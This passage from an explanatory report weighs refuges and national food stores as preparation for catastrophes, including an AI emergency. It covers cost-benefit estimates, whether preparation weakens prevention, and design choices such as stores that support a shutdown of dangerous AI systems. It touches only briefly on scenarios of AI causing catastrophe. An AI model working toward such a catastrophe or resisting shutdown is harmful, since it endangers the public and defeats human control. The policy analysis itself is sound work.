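5. The benefit comes later than the cost, so they discount it at 7 per cent a year for ten years. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

A refuge for a hundred people does badly on the same test. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85 per cent per decade. Even if the refuge always worked, it would save an average of one life per decade, worth about $7 million. That benefit comes to $70,000 per place, which would have to cover ten years of food, staff and maintenance as well as the cost of building the refuge.

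They think governments should still fund refuges if citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. American regulators have counted this kind of willingness to pay before, such as how much people who do not use wheelchairs would give to make buildings accessible. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

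If the money for refuges comes from a separate moral commitment, it need not reduce what people pay for their own safety. A government using this method would also have no reason to cut prevention after building a refuge, because the refuge saves almost none of the lives that justified the prevention. This is a strong but limited answer to the worry that preparation will reassure people and so weaken prevention.

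The answer is weaker for people who care mainly about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of permanently ruining humanity's future, for an overall risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but halving the other afterwards removes only a quarter of a point. A refuge that halved the chance that an outbreak causes permanent ruin would therefore make preventing the outbreak worth half as much to these people.

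The two sources of money are also less separate in practice. Shulman and Thornley say that prevention suffers from a collective action problem, since someone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets little of the benefit. They want people who care about the long-term future to do the campaigning. Those people would also be likely to support refuges, so the two causes would compete for their time and money.

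People might become more concerned, however, if they thought more about what extinction would mean. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences. A campaign for refuges might have a similar effect and win supporters for prevention too, although it is easier to agree that extinction is terrible than to pay to avoid it.

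### Design choices

Builders of refuges and stores can try to interrupt the steps by which preparation weakens prevention. No published study appears to compare different designs, so the evidence for each design choice is indirect.

| Choice | What it might interrupt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect everyone, not just a few | Leaders relaxing because they are safer than the public | Much more money |
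| Build stores that are useful in several disasters | People concluding that experts expect an AI catastrophe | Stores that suit an AI emergency less well |
| Tie funding to prevention spending | Money moving away from prevention | Less preparation |
| Build in secret | The public feeling reassured or discouraged | A plan that few people can use or check |
| Call it insurance | People concluding that the builders expect to fail | Possible false reassurance |

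The case for protecting everyone is the best supported, although it rests mostly on theory. In the worked model, unequal protection makes relaxation dangerous. Only widespread stores make a national shutdown easier to bear. Ministers in a bunker with their own food and power would also suffer little from a mistaken shutdown, so they might order one too readily. They do need some protection, because somebody has to govern and restart the power stations.

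The cost would be large but not prohibitive. At an assumed $2 per person per day, three months of food for 330 million Americans would cost about $59 billion, before storage and replacement. Companies are unlikely to pay for it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) cites the argument that individual organisations invest too little in resilience because its benefits are so widely spread.

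Stores that also help after an earthquake or a volcanic eruption, like seed vaults, reveal little about what their builders think of AI and are easier to justify politically. Participants in the RAND exercises looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever had launched the attack, such as stronger defences for critical infrastructure. But a general-purpose store may fail during a network shutdown if it takes orders online. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that any shutdown plan specify which functions must continue through independent alternatives. A store that nobody connects with AI also loses any benefit that comes from reminding people of the danger.

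A rule tying funding to prevention could, for instance, require a foundation to spend four dollars on prevention for every dollar it spends on a refuge. This limits the diversion of money and should make the refuge look less like a sign of giving up, though nobody has tested whether it does. The rule is easy to evade, because a foundation that already spends $40 million on prevention could build a $10 million refuge without spending more on prevention. The rule works better if only increases in prevention spending count, though a donor interested only in feeding people might then give nothing.

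Secrecy hides the preparation from voters but not from the leaders who may relax because of it. It also brings the problems that quiet or absent planning caused in Britain and Greece. Secrecy defeats much of the purpose of stores that support a shutdown, because people need to know where to get food, and deterrence works only if the threat is visible. A government could publish what it has stored and how people will receive it while keeping some locations secret.

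Calling a refuge insurance avoids suggesting that its builders expect to fail. But the word may reassure people who should not feel safe, because insurance normally pays the person who bought it, while a refuge for a hundred strangers would not protect the people who funded it. Saying that the builders expect to need the refuge avoids this false reassurance but invites fatalism. Experiments on geoengineering found that presenting a remedy as a major solution could reduce support for prevention, so modest wording is probably safer. Stores that support a shutdown can be described more accurately, as supplies that would help the country cope with turning dangerous systems off. This description tells people what prevention would involve and gives them a reason to think it could work.
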